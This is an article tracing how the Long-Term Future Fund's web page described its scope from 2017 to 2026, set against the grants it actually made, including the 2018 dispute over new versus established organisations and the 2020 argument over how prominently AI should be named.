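# The Long-Term Future Fund's web page and what it said the fund would pay for, 2017 to 2026

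## What the fund was, and how its page first described it (2017 to August 2018)

The Long-Term Future Fund was a charitable fund that made grants, most of them small, from 2017 to August 2026. It aimed to reduce global catastrophic risks, which are risks of worldwide harm, such as from an engineered pandemic or the loss of control over advanced AI. The gravest of these are existential risks, which threaten human extinction or permanent damage to humanity's prospects. The fund gave special attention to AI and biological catastrophes, according to *Long-Term Future Fund*, an entry on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement. Effective altruists try to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good. Many of the fund's donors came from that movement, and many held some form of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future, including the lives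 of people not yet born, is a major moral priority.

The fund was part of EA Funds, a platform started in 2017 by the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity registered in the UK and the US. (In August 2026 EA Funds closed the fund and opened the Transformative AI Fund in its place.) Donors on the platform choose the cause they think matters most, and a fund manager, working alone or on a committee, chooses the grants. Vaughan (2017), in *EA Funds beta launch*, compared the arrangement to a mutual fund. The manager works out what would help, which charities do it well, and which of them have a budget gap that nobody else will fill. The last question is hard for an amateur because the answer depends on what the big funders are planning.

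Donors gave up a good deal of control in exchange. Vaughan explained that a donation became the Centre's property, that the manager could only recommend a grant, and that the Centre's trustees had to approve it. He also listed cases in which the Centre might have to use its own discretion, including a manager recommending grants "not in keeping with the description of the fund". The description therefore had some standing, and was the closest thing donors had to terms for how their donations would be used.

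That description was on the fund page, the Long-Term Future Fund's page on the EA Funds website. People looking for funding also had reason to read it, since they could learn from it whether it was worth asking the fund to support their kind of work.

### The launch and the unsettled name

The Centre for Effective Altruism announced the EA Funds, four in all, in *Introducing the EA Funds* on 8 February 2017. One was "Long-run future", under Nick Beckstead, who was also to run a fund for building the effective altruism movement. Beckstead worked at Open Philanthropy, a much larger grantmaker in the same fields, and all the first managers came from there or from the charity evaluator GiveWell. The Centre chose them because it trusted their judgement and because they knew which gaps Open Philanthropy was going to leave. It reasoned that, at worst, a donation would add to Open Philanthropy's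 own spending in the area, which the Centre still considered a great outcome.

Less than three weeks later, Vaughan's launch post listed the fund as "Far Future", and one of the Centre's staff used the same name in a reply below it. A third name, "Long-Term Future Fund", was in use by 20 April, the date Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* gives for a forum post announcing a grant from the fund under that name. The third name remained in use, although the page's address still ended in "far-future". EA Funds' notice *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* now appears at that address. None of the three names contains the word "AI" or "risk", so donors had to rely on the description for any mention of either.

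### The first known wording

The earliest wording comes from quotations in an argument on the EA Forum in the summer of 2018. Evan Gaensbauer, a member of the movement who was not a donor to the funds, quoted parts of the page in Gaensbauer (2018), *The EA Community and Long-Term Future Funds Lack Transparency and Accountability*, posted on 23 July. Beckstead quoted more of it in a reply on 2 August. The quotations establish only what the page said that summer, but some of the text is probably as old as the launch, since the description is in the future tense and Beckstead spoke of the wording as something he had failed to correct at the time of writing.

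The description was two sentences. The first was "This fund will support organizations that work on improving long-term outcomes for humanity." The second was a forecast that grants would "likely go to organizations that seek to reduce global catastrophic risks", with a closing phrase that singled out the risks from advanced AI.

Further down, under a heading about what the fund might support, the Centre referred readers to Beckstead's biography and its list of past grantees. It gave three examples: the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a research centre at Cambridge; the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from powerful technologies; and the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. The Centre said their activities were likely to include research into existential risks and how to reduce them, and work on making AI "robust and beneficial".

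The quoted text mentions only organisations as recipients. It does not mention individuals, who would later matter a great deal to the fund, or upskilling grants, which give a person money to live on while learning the skills for work in a field. It also does not list project types. AI alignment research (technical work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend) fits easily under the phrase about beneficial AI, but the term does not appear. Also absent are AI governance (work on the laws, policies and institutions that shape how AI is developed and used) and field-building (bringing people into a field or supporting those already there). Donors could learn from the page what the fund's aim was and who chose the grants, but for nearly everything else they had to look at whom Beckstead had funded before.

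The section headed "Why might you choose not to donate to this fund?" was central to the dispute. In it, the Centre described two sorts of donors who might prefer to give elsewhere. The first sort liked to support established organisations. The Centre wrote that the manager had "a track record of funding newer organizations" and that "this trend is likely to continue" so long as promising opportunities existed. The second sort doubted that the field could use more money, since Open Philanthropy had entered it and Beckstead was finding it harder to spot opportunities as promising and neglected as before. By 20 April 2017 the Centre had added a paragraph on how far donors to the fund had to trust Open Philanthropy.

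### The first grant

The fund's first grant went to the kind of newer organisation the warning described. EA Funds' *March 2017* (2017) records a payment of $14,838.02 on 21 March 2017 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a non-profit that offered administrative help, expert consultations and technical support to researchers working on existential risk. It was meant to operate outside any one university so that it could move faster than a university could. The organisation was so new that the first archived snapshot of its website, according to Timelines Wiki, dates from 17 March, four days before the payment.

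Its founder, Andrew Critch, had asked for $50,000. Beckstead gave everything the fund then held and took the rest from two other sources, one of them the EA Giving Group, a pool of donors' money he already managed. He wrote that the basic idea made sense to him, that he knew Critch and believed Critch could make it happen, and that he could check a year or two later how helpful it had been. He saw himself as "a natural first funder" for new endeavours of this kind, so he did not look hard into whether somebody else would have paid.

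In the spring of 2017, that write-up and the fund page together gave a fairly clear picture of a fund that would make small, quick, speculative grants to new groups, chosen by someone who knew the people involved.

### The dispute over new and established organisations

The fund then stopped making grants. In January 2018 Henry Stanley pointed out on the forum that $348,167, roughly 95% of what the fund had taken in, was unallocated (Stanley 2018, *EA Funds hands out money very infrequently*). In April he complained that the funds had no schedule, that they held their money as cash, and that the longer a fund held donations, the more likely the manager's intentions were to diverge from the donors' (Stanley 2018, *How to improve EA Funds*). By then the reported balance was above $1 million, partly because of a rush of cryptocurrency donations.

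Beckstead published an update the same month. He planned to spend all of the fund's money by July, on organisations he knew and had supported before, and expected to make grants about once a year after that. He was not reviewing unsolicited proposals for small new projects because he had no time to vet them properly. He thought badly vetted projects could do real damage, for instance by representing important ideas poorly, or by continuing after they had failed and keeping better ones out. He suggested that people with such projects try EA Grants, a separate programme run by the Centre.

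Gaensbauer's July post compared this update with the fund page. Donors had read on the page that the trend towards newer organisations was likely to continue, but Beckstead now said he would mostly back familiar ones. He was sending newcomers to EA Grants, which was closed to applications. Gaensbauer accused the funds of "quietly going back on the impression effective altruists were given". He added that the managers of the platform's two other funds, who also had demanding jobs elsewhere, had paid out $1.5 million and about $750,000 that spring. He urged people to stop giving to Beckstead's two funds until the Centre produced a better plan.

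Beckstead's first reply, the same day, was mainly about speed. He had focused on Open Philanthropy, which had far more money, because most of the grants he wanted to make could go through it. He hoped new projects would get money from EA Grants and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which had by then begun inviting proposals.

In his second reply, on 2 August, he quoted the description and the passage on past grantees, and argued that neither promised to favour new organisations. He thought the natural reading was that donors were giving him money to regrant at his discretion among organisations in effective altruism and catastrophic risk. He conceded that the warning might suggest a focus on emerging groups, and he regretted its wording. He said he had meant only that he might fund many such groups and that donors should know the risks, and that "may" would have been better than "likely",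 which was too strong. He thought a few other statements on the page could be misread in the same way.

He also explained what had changed since the launch, when he had not decided how to divide the money between established and new organisations. EA Grants had started, and he had found fewer new organisations that he wanted to prioritise than he had expected. Both were reasons to favour established organisations. Open Philanthropy's support for established organisations had also grown faster than he foresaw, which was a reason to favour new ones, but not a strong enough reason to change his mind.

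The money went out on 15 August. Together with the Berkeley grant, the four payments that Beckstead (2018), in *July 2018*, reported from this fund make up everything it granted under him:

| Recipient | What it does | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (2017) | Support for existential-risk researchers | $14,838 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | AI alignment research | $488,994 |
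| Center for Applied Rationality | Workshops on reasoning | $174,021 |
| Centre for Effective Altruism | Builds the movement; runs EA Funds | $162,537 |
| 80,000 Hours | Careers advice | $91,450 |

The 2018 payments totalled $917,002 and all went to established organisations. Less than 2% of the money Beckstead granted from the fund went to a new organisation. He suggested that the 2018 recipients spend the money on saving staff time, through better electronics or help with childcare, because they were much less short of funds than before. He ruled out university-based groups because university rules make that sort of spending difficult, which excluded the first of the three examples on the fund page.

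Beckstead read the page's description correctly, since it contains no timetable and nothing about an organisation's age or size. The list of past grantees supports his reading less than he thought. Vaughan had presented Beckstead as an early funder, naming the Cambridge centre and the Future of Life Institute among the groups he had backed near their beginnings. By 2018 the same names looked like a list of established institutions, so a donor could take the list as a sign that the fund would support either new organisations or established ones.

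The warning is harder to explain away, because donors who wanted to support established organisations would have learned from it that this was probably the wrong fund, and the fund then gave nearly all its money to such organisations. Changing "likely" to "may" would have softened the forecast but left those donors with the same advice. The sentence was conditional on promising opportunities continuing to exist, and Beckstead did report finding fewer than he expected. But donors could not see that, and the warning was still on the page in July, three months after he had publicly announced a different plan.

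Gaensbauer also overreached in arguing that donors had been led to expect plenty of room for more funding. He cited the page's second warning, which was that there might not be much, and that warning proved accurate.

The launch post supports both interpretations. Vaughan told donors that the funds could pay for "unusual, risky or time-sensitive projects" that Open Philanthropy might avoid, and that they could give extra money to organisations that Open Philanthropy already supported but did not want to make dependent on a single funder. The 2018 grants are a fair example of the second use. But the plan Beckstead described in his resignation statement that summer was closer to the first. He was to make grants that he wanted to make but couldn't through Open Philanthropy, though there turned out to be few of these.

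The description was also loose about which kinds of work the fund would support. About 28% of the August money went to 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, which are mainly organisations for building the movement. Beckstead explained that several of the grantees worked on both effective altruism and longtermism and could have qualified for either of his funds. He noted that the Centre's share would pay for a project to expand academic research on global priorities. The phrase "improving long-term outcomes for humanity" is broad enough to cover all this, but the sentence about catastrophic risks covers it only if read loosely.

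By 4 August Gaensbauer had withdrawn any suggestion of bad faith and was blaming the Centre for failing to update the page as the fund manager's thinking changed. He doubted that the money had been wasted, since donors would probably have picked much the same charities themselves, but he thought they had lost time.

The Centre for Effective Altruism conceded much of this in *EA Funds* (2018), an update from that summer. It admitted that it had put the platform aside earlier in the year and should have been open about it. It had assumed that its managers would easily find good grants their own institutions were reluctant to make, which had not always been true. It was therefore changing the site to tell donors who knew the field well that they might do better by giving directly, especially to an early project they had come across themselves. The page kept a section of reasons not to donate,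 and a later copy on Manifund, another funding platform, still has one. The same update announced Beckstead's resignation. He had told the Centre in the spring that he wanted to step down, and the search for successors had begun in late May, two months before Gaensbauer's post. In October, *Announcing new EA Funds management teams* (2018) named the committee that would take over.

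## The committee's wider offer and the dispute over how prominent AI should be (October 2018 to December 2020)

In October 2018 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) replaced Beckstead with a committee of five. Matt Fallshaw, a founder of Bellroy and Trike Apps, chaired it, and the other members were Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka, Matt Wage and Alex Zhu. Beckstead stayed on as an adviser, joined by Jonas Vollmer of the EA Foundation. CEA expected a team to spend more total time finding and checking grants, write them up at greater length, and know more people worth funding. It also scheduled grants for November, February and June, which addressed an old complaint that the fund had no schedule.

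The announcement included a new statement of scope. The managers would consider "any causes focused on improving the long term future", but expected to favour research into existential risks and ways of reducing them, and especially work on making advanced AI "robust and beneficial". These preferences closely match the fund page's earlier text, in which the Centre described the activities of Beckstead's past grantees. The phrase "any causes" was new, and wider than anything in that description. The statement also did not specify who could receive a grant, whereas the earlier page had mentioned only organisations.

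Fallshaw chose the members in consultation with the Centre's Marek Duda. His reasons included their intelligence, knowledge and connections. He had recently left the board of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and still spent nearly half his working time on its projects. One commenter asked what qualified the committee to judge research proposals, and Fallshaw replied that it would consult outside experts when it did not know enough. The commenter objected that only active researchers in a field can judge proposals in it, as in medicine or physics, and that experts should therefore assess every proposal.

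The first grants followed on 30 November, after a very short application round. The Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2018* (2018) reports $95,500 in grants:

| Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | AI alignment research | $40,000 |
| Jan Kulveit | Summer school on AI safety | $21,000 |
| Ozzie Gooen | Online forecasting community | $20,000 |
| Ought | Applying alignment ideas to practical uses | $10,000 |
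| Orpheus Lummis and Vaughn DiMarco | Informal AI safety conference | about $4,500 |

About 79% of the money went to work on AI. The managers thought Ought needed staff more than money, and gave it a grant partly to show donors and applicants the type of organisation they were likely to fund.

On 20 December the Long-Term Future Fund (2018) took questions on the forum, and somebody asked when it would pay for work on catastrophic risks other than AI. One of the managers replied that the committee was "absolutely open to" such work. He said he was most worried about AI but thought another catastrophe might also threaten human survival, and he expected the fund to make grants to reduce other risks.

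### The project types on the application form

The managers listed four examples of specific project types on the application form. The committee had used the same four in its first call for applications in November 2018. Habryka (2019), in *Long Term Future Fund application is closing this Friday (October 11th)*, linked to the form in autumn 2019, and Habryka (2020), in *Long Term Future Fund application is closing this Friday (June 12th)*, quoted the examples on 11 June 2020. Only the suggested grant size changed much, with the ceiling rising from about $40,000 in 2018 to about $100,000 by the middle of 2019.

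On the 2020 form, the managers said they were "particularly interested in small teams and individuals" who were trying to get a project off the ground, or who needed less than existing grantmakers were likely to give. They put the range at $10,000 to about $100,000 but also invited larger projects. The lower limit was set for administrative reasons and was not very firm, since the committee had given the informal AI safety conference less than half that amount in its first round. *Long-Term Future Fund and EA Meta Fund applications open until June 12th* (2020), the call for that summer's round, gave a new minimum of $5,000, though the form Habryka quoted still had $10,000.

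The first example was spending a few months, perhaps over a summer, researching an open problem in AI alignment or AI strategy and producing some blog posts or videos about it. A person could apply without a university post or plans for a journal article.

The second example was a few months building a web app that might remove an operations bottleneck at organisations working on existential risk, which would involve no research. The third was an upskilling grant for a few months learning a field in preparation for later work. The suggested subjects were microeconomics and functional programming. The last was a year testing an idea that might grow into an organisation, which is the closest of the four to what Beckstead had done for the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative.

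Only the first example mentions AI, and none mentions pandemics. The managers said the list was not exhaustive and directed readers to the fund page for more detail, especially the write-ups of past grants. This was probably good advice, because the write-ups contained the managers' decisions and their reasons. But it meant that applicants had to work out the fund's scope from several places.

By the end of 2020 most grants were going to individuals, including all but one in the November 2020 round, as a questioner on the forum noted. Habryka explained that Open Philanthropy very rarely made grants below about $300,000, and that many donors avoided giving to individuals because such gifts were usually not tax-deductible. The Centre had the legal arrangements to make them deductible. Adam Gleave, an AI researcher who had joined the committee, added that most AI safety organisations could grow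 by only 10–30% a year while still mentoring new staff properly, and that grants to individuals gave talented people something to do in the meantime.

Asya Bergal, another new member, was especially keen on paying people to move into AI safety from other fields. Bergal reasoned that if the person proved good at it, the fund had in a sense paid for a lifetime of good work. Applicants could not have known this from an example about microeconomics.

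### The opening sentences of December 2020

In September 2020, the Long-Term Future Fund's managers promised a public question session and a document on how they chose grants, partly because donors and applicants had asked for more openness (*Long Term Future Fund September 2020 grants*, 2020). EA Funds had surveyed donors earlier that year. The question session ran on the EA Forum from 4 to 7 December, and the fund invited complaints as well as questions. By then the committee consisted of Wage, Toner, Habryka, Gleave and Bergal, and Vollmer was running EA Funds.

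The managers introduced the fund with the two sentences that opened the fund page at the time. In the first, they wrote that the fund aimed to "positively influence the long-term trajectory of civilization" by making grants to address global catastrophic risks, "especially potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence and pandemics". In the second, they added that they sought to "promote, implement, and advocate for longtermist ideas" and to otherwise make future generations more likely to flourish.

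Both sentences differ from the description donors read in 2018, which singled out AI and no other risk. Pandemics now had as much prominence as AI. The promotion of longtermist ideas was also new, and gave the fund a clearer basis for grants like those Beckstead had made to 80,000 Hours and the Centre.

### The argument over the wording

Asked about the fund's biggest mistake, Gleave named unclear messaging, especially to new donors. Many donors had complained in the survey that the fund did not pay for work on climate change, and others were surprised by how many grants concerned AI. The team had since edited the page to make its focus areas more explicit. EA Funds had added a climate fund run by Founders Pledge, and Vollmer had emailed the disappointed donors to suggest they switch to it.

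One commenter, arguing from the donors' side, agreed about the problem but thought the edited page was still "extremely unclear". The commenter thought a description further down was much better. In it, the managers wrote that the fund was open to work on any global catastrophic risk, including extreme climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, but that "grants so far have prioritized projects addressing risks posed by artificial intelligence", which they expected to continue at least in the short term. This passage was about 1,500 words into the page, in the sixth subsection of the sixth section. The commenter wanted it in the first paragraph and believed it had once been there.

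That recollection is about half right, judging by the wording Gaensbauer and Beckstead quoted in 2018. The description then mentioned AI and left out pandemics, so a donor who read only the top of the page would have had a better idea of the later grants than a donor in December 2020. But it was a forecast of the sort of organisation the fund would support, and it did not say that AI had received most of the money. It could not have said so at the launch in 2017, because the fund had not yet made any grants. The commenter may also have remembered a version from 2019 or early 2020, before the edit that Gleave mentioned.

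Vollmer replied that the opening sentence was "quite explicit" and that he was not sure how to improve it. He asked whether the commenter wanted to remove the mention of pandemics or thought "especially" was too weak. He said the fund made few grants for work on pandemics largely because few people applied for them. The page was meant for applicants as well as donors, he added, and giving pandemics less emphasis might reduce those applications further. Gleave had written elsewhere in the thread that he was about equally excited by extra work on biosecurity and on AI, and Vollmer mostly agreed.

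Vollmer explained why AI came first by referring to arguments that others in effective altruism had made at length, such as an Open Philanthropy report, and to the fund's comparative advantage. He thought the funds should be more open about how they set priorities, and liked the idea of each publishing a two-year strategy, though this would take a lot of time. He also linked to a spreadsheet of all EA Funds grants, which the commenter had wanted, and put a proper database on his list of possible projects for 2021.

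The commenter quickly classified the grants in the spreadsheet and found that AI had received over half of all the money granted. This was about 19 times as much as pandemics, which had received five grants worth $114,000. Forecasting had received 2.5 times as much as pandemics, and rationality training more than four times as much, so pandemics were not a high priority even among the causes other than AI. Open Philanthropy, which also prioritised both risks, had spent about $1.50 on AI for every $1 on biosecurity. The commenter would have accepted the page's wording at that ratio, but thought that $19 to $1 needed an explicit explanation.

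The figure is rough and implies about $2.2 million for AI. The spreadsheet covered all EA Funds grants, so that total probably includes the $488,994 that Beckstead gave MIRI in 2018, before the committee existed. Without that grant, the ratio would still be nearly 15 to 1.

Vollmer's point about applications is a better defence, though it fits somewhat poorly with what his colleagues wrote. Gleave said that the fund had received "a reasonable number of biosecurity applications in recent rounds", though substantially fewer than for AI, and had accepted relatively few of them. Many were proposals to raise awareness in general, and he wanted to see a clearer path to impact. By his account, more applications would have helped only if they were also better. The commenter doubted that waiting for applications was a good way to find biosecurity projects at all, since few effective altruists worked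 in the field and its big institutions were unlikely to apply to a fund of this size. If the managers wanted to attract biosecurity applicants, the application form was an obvious place to do it, but the version in use that June had no biosecurity example.

The managers also gave two different impressions of why the money had gone to AI. One of them wrote in the thread that scores varied more between applications in the same cause than between causes, so ranking the causes rarely decided a grant. In that case, the 19 to 1 ratio mostly reflected who applied and how good their proposals were. But a donor who got 1,500 words into the page would have read that the grants "prioritized" AI and that the grantmakers expected to keep doing so, which sounds much more like a policy. The commenter asked whether the managers had made that decision or whether it was made by whoever had appointed a team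 with mostly AI backgrounds. Vollmer did not answer this directly. He agreed with many of the commenter's points and said EA Funds was working on several of them, but that he did not have time to engage much more and could not share everything.

The commenter then proposed replacement wording and received a one-word thank-you. In it, the fund would say that it aimed to influence civilisation's long-term trajectory through grants that "address global catastrophic risks or promote the adoption of longtermist thinking". It would add that many grants so far had prioritised AI, that the grantmakers expected this to continue in the short term, and that the fund welcomed applications for a broader range of work. The proposal drops the mention of pandemics but keeps the invitation to other applicants, which partly addresses Vollmer's worry.

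Another person found the existing sentence clear enough, and suggested explaining that most grants went to AI work because most applications were for AI work. They also thought "Global Catastrophic Risk Fund" would be a better name. Vollmer preferred the current name, because grants for forecasting and long-term institutions went beyond catastrophic risks and some managers were probably keen on other ways of improving the long-term future.

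The commenter finally asked whether the sentence at the top of the page or the one about past grants described the fund more accurately. Someone on the fund's side replied that both were accurate. Donors could learn the fund's aims from the opening sentence, and its past and immediate future grants from the later one. If an excellent new biosecurity organisation applied in the next round, most of the money might go to it, and only the opening sentence would have prepared donors for that. The respondent conceded that the later sentence would give most people better predictions if applications stayed much as they were. They also raised the possibility of summarising past grants by percentage near the top of the page, but worried that the summary would be hard to keep up to date.

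The commenter's argument is stronger. The opening sentence was about "making grants", and a new donor would take it as a description of where the money went. In December 2018 a manager had predicted grants to reduce other risks, and two years later work on pandemics had received $114,000. Even a sincere aim can be a poor guide to what the next round will fund. Stating both the aim and where the money had gone, as the commenter wanted, would have added one sentence.

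The donors who complained had done so before the edit, so the survey is weaker evidence for the commenter's side than it seems. Moving the later passage to the top would also not have prevented every misunderstanding. That passage included extreme climate change among the risks the fund was open to, but Bergal listed climate change mitigation among the things she was not excited to fund. She thought climate change was unlikely to threaten human survival directly and was not very neglected, though research might change her mind.

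The managers did not adopt the proposed wording. Nearly three years later, *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Linch, 2023) still introduced the fund with the same sentence about AI and pandemics.

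## The later text, read line by line against the grants (2021 to mid-2026)

The fund page opened with the sentence about AI and pandemics. Further down, the managers described which projects they would support, in a passage that did not change for more than two years. Manifund's copy probably dates from the second half of 2023, because it lists Caleb Parikh, who led EA Funds, as the fund's temporary head, and Asya Bergal had said that summer that she would step down as chair by the end of October. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, saved part of the page on 20 March 2026. Granted AI's *Long-Term Future Fund grants*, a listing on a site for people looking for funding, has a longer extract from the same spring.

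### The focus areas

The managers began with a "broad remit to make grants that promote, implement and advocate for longtermist ideas". They went on to say that many of their grants dealt with risks from advanced AI, or built infrastructure and advocated for longtermist projects. They also welcomed applications on long-term institutional reform and on other global catastrophic risks, such as pandemics or nuclear conflict. Then they listed what they intended to support:

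- projects that directly reduce existential risks through technical research, policy analysis, advocacy or demonstration projects
- training for researchers or practitioners who work on existential risks, help with recruitment, and infrastructure for people on longtermist projects
- promoting long-term thinking

The opening words, about promoting longtermist ideas, are the least accurate part. The fund paid for a great deal of work such as six-month studies of the inside of a neural network, which does not promote longtermist ideas in any ordinary sense. The list is closer to the grants, but it leaves out "AI" and the terms most applicants would have used for their own work, so they had to translate it.

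The translation is not difficult with the grant records at hand. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *April 2023*, listed most of the 327 grants the fund paid for between January 2022 and April 2023. Four of them fit the list like this:

| Kind of work | Where it fits in the list | A grant from the records |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment research | Technical research | John Wentworth, a year's research on natural abstractions, $180,000 |
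| AI governance | Policy analysis, advocacy | Centre for the Governance of AI, a new academic group, $401,537 |
| Upskilling | Training | Amrita Nair, three months' study of technical AI safety, $1,000 |
| Field-building | Training, recruitment, infrastructure | SERI MATS, an eight-week programme pairing new alignment researchers with mentors, $316,000 |

Upskilling grants match the page's wording least closely. The managers offered training for people "who work to mitigate existential risks", which sounds like people already in the field. Nair's grant was to test whether alignment suited her and perhaps move into it as a career, and she received another $5,000 the following February. The records contain dozens of similar grants, up to $110,000 for one anonymous person's year of study. In an appendix that the fund's lawyers had asked for, Parikh gave an explanation that would have been useful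 on the fund page, that people seeking career support should show a strong interest in a priority area such as biosecurity or AI risk through their experience, credentials or a well-informed application.

It is harder to say whether these grants worked. When readers of the report asked the Long-Term Future Fund (2023) how many recipients went on to useful work, a staff member replied that internal checks suggested the grants were often pretty useful, but that nothing was public yet. The fund had been making large numbers of these grants for only a few years.

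### The welcome to other risks

The managers also made grants outside AI. In one round in spring 2021, according to EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021), they gave $160,000 to three people working on pandemics: Po-Shen Loh for an app, Joel Becker for research during an economics PhD and Toby Bonvoisin for a doctorate on modelling outbreaks. That was more than the $114,000 a commenter had counted in such grants from the fund's start to December 2020, though the managers expected to get back up to $100,000 of the $160,000. They also gave $135,000 to the Legal Priorities Project, which does longtermist legal research and is about as close to institutional reform as the grants came.

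The records for January 2022 to April 2023 also include many biosecurity grants, such as $85,000 to Jade Zaslavsky for machine-learning models that detect genetic engineering in pathogens. There are far fewer grants on nuclear war. Bergal and colleagues listed $5,000 for a book about a contemporary nuclear strike and $40,250 for Will Aldred, who was to spend part of the time learning AI strategy. The last item on the list, promoting long-term thinking, might cover $15,000 for a science-fiction or fantasy novel based on the effective altruism community and $70,000 for research on effective altruism and longtermism.

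In *Does the Long-Term Future Fund provide funding for anything, besides AI and biosecurity*, FJehn (2025) compared the projects the page welcomed with the grants and could not find any recent project on a catastrophic risk outside those two areas. FJehn had applied for funding for such projects and knew several other people who had, so a lack of applications did not seem to be the reason.

FJehn was nearly right about the published grants. *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 payout recommendations* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) lists the grants from May 2023 onwards, and one clear exception is $16,000 for Wikiciv, a wiki with instructions for rebuilding technology after a catastrophe. The published grants don't show applicants' odds, because a cause can receive few grants if its proposals are weak. In 2023, a reader asked what share of applications outside AI and biosecurity the fund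 accepted. The fund replied that nobody had a good breakdown of grants by cause or knew that acceptance rate.

EA Funds built the public database that Jonas Vollmer had listed as a possible project in 2020. Its *Grants Database* has 1,591 grants from all the funds between 2017 and 2025. Visitors can filter them by fund, date, grantee and size, but not by cause, so anybody with FJehn's question has to read the descriptions or download the data and classify the grants themselves.

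### The four featured grants

Granted AI's extract of the 2026 page has four short descriptions, all about AI, under the heading "Featured grants with outstanding outcomes". Readers can work out from the grant records who received the money and what the managers thought they were funding.

A grant from January 2022 gave Logan Smith $40,000 for six months to create language-model tools that would help alignment researchers by giving feedback and generating content. Zhang and colleagues explained that the fund went on paying Smith $40,000 every six months for two years, and that the managers were excited by a later result. Smith's team had used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler pieces, to find directions in language models that people could interpret. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published similar research around the same time. A senior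 figure in the field told the managers that Anthropic's work was much more valuable because only it gave enough evidence for others to build on. Zhang found this plausible but wasn't fully convinced. The grant easily fits "technical research", though its description would not have led a reader to expect work on interpreting models.

Robert Miles makes videos about AI safety. His $121,575 grant covered a $71,000 stipend and about $50,000 for contractors and other costs. In the older copy of the page, the managers justified paying for his videos as recruitment, on the grounds that many technically minded people do not know their skills apply to alignment, though the work could also count as advocacy. The fund had been his first significant funder. Zhang thought the videos, which got 100,000 to 200,000 views each, were excellent and that Miles's other projects were less valuable. Miles had also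 gone about a year without a new video before releasing a long one.

The $98,000 for Jeffrey Ladish paid for six months of his time and the costs of starting an organisation, Palisade Research. The page's description of it, a "cybersecurity & alignment risk assessment org", sounds rather neutral, but Parikh's reasons for the grant were more political. He hoped that telling the public and decision-makers about catastrophic risks would increase support for slowing down AI, and he was particularly keen on demonstrations of what AI could do in cyberattacks. Palisade planned two or three of these for policymakers, in time for Senator Chuck Schumer's efforts towards an AI bill. The grant therefore covers both advocacy and demonstration projects, and it is the best example of why those words were in the list. Parikh was usually sceptical of people who went into policy-related work without first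 having a more junior job in the area, but he thought Ladish was being sensible about the dangers.

Sage Bergerson's $2,500 was for five months of part-time work on a paper about access to computing power, with the research group Epoch, a team at MIT and the Centre for the Governance of AI. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, a sister fund with the same grantmaking team, describes the result on its page *Sage Bergerson*. The paper found that academics were taking a smaller part in research that needs a lot of computing, especially on large general-purpose models, and raised the concern that outsiders would scrutinise industry's models less. This work comes under "policy analysis" in the list on the Long-Term Future Fund's page. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund used plainer labels, with "AI Policy and Governance" for this grant and "Technical research" and "Building research capacity" for others.

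### What changed between 2023 and 2026

The managers left the focus areas alone but edited the text around them. The older copy still has the opening from December 2020, about influencing civilisation's long-term trajectory. The 2026 version instead opens with "We make grants that address global catastrophic risks", and keeps the special mention of advanced AI and pandemics. It then has a shorter sentence about promoting longtermist ideas and helping future generations flourish. The page still gives pandemics the same prominence as AI, so the old complaint about this still applies.

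A copy on a donation site, saved in January 2025, still has the long opening, so the managers probably shortened it after that, unless the site was using old text.

The managers also changed how they described the research they had supported. They replaced "robust and beneficial" AI, which had been on the page since at least 2018, with "safe and secure" AI, and added that the fund had been among the first funders of this research. They kept the rest of the sentence, about setting priorities between causes and identifying existential risks. The change makes little difference to what an applicant could ask for.

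The examples of impact changed more. In Manifund's copy the managers described their support for individual researchers, forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Foretold, events for researchers, the research lab Ought, and Miles's videos. By March 2026, Longterm Wiki's copy shows, the examples were:

- a benchmark for how language models generalise instructions
- digital infrastructure for AI safety
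- surveys of the public and experts on AI governance and forecasting
- a summit on biological risks
- an independent research programme in AI safety

Forecasting no longer had its own entry and was now part of an item about AI. Only the biorisk summit was clearly about something other than AI, and the older page had also listed a biosecurity summit.

The benchmark shows how small a grant could be. Joshua Clymer received $1,500 to rent computing power and test whether models that learn to follow instructions on easy tasks also follow them on hard ones. The models did not naturally do this, even when the researchers were fairly confident that the models knew the right answers. The 2026 examples would have given a donor a much better idea of the fund's usual work than reading about Metaculus in 2023, even though the stated scope had not changed.

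### Seven reasons not to donate

The section on reasons to give elsewhere, which had caused the trouble in 2018, grew to seven reasons. According to the managers, donors might prefer another fund or charity if they:

- **doubt that anyone can reliably improve the long-term future.** An organisation can measure whether the public supports its ideas, but not whether that support will make the distant future better.
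- **give less moral weight to future or possible beings.** The managers' example was the person-affecting view, on which an act is bad only if it is bad for someone, so nobody has a duty to create people.
- **prefer established organisations.**
- **think the field has enough money,** since Open Philanthropy might pay for many of the same projects.
- **know of something better** from their own research.
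- **are sceptical about the risks from advanced AI.**
- **want to improve the future in a different way.** Most of the grants were meant to make it more likely that humanity has a future at all. Some donors would rather prevent suffering, or raise the chance of an extremely good future.

In the first two cases, the managers suggested the Global Health and Development Fund instead. All seven headings were still on the page in 2026.

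The warning about established organisations has the most history. In Manifund's copy, the managers wrote that recent grants had mostly gone to newer organisations and individual researchers, and that "this trend is likely to continue" while promising opportunities existed. Beckstead had regretted the word "likely" in 2018, when he was about to give nearly everything to established organisations. The forecast came true under the committee. The recorded grants are mostly stipends for individuals, with some seed money, such as $195,000 for Leap Laboratories, a new organisation studying how AI models work internally. The managers had also added individuals to the sentence, so it described the fund fairly.

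The warning about room for more funding was more out of date. Open Philanthropy had provided about 45% of the fund's money in 2022, but the fund was trying to become more independent of it. On 3 July 2023 the fund had $992,870 in reserve and had recently been spending about $1 million a month. It had put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the grants it would otherwise have made. A donor who read that Open Philanthropy might fund the good opportunities could easily have concluded that the fund didn't need the money, even though it was close to running out.

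In 2020, a commenter wanted a sentence about prioritising AI at the top of the page. The later text included that sentence in the passage for sceptics about AI. In Manifund's copy, it comes second from the end.

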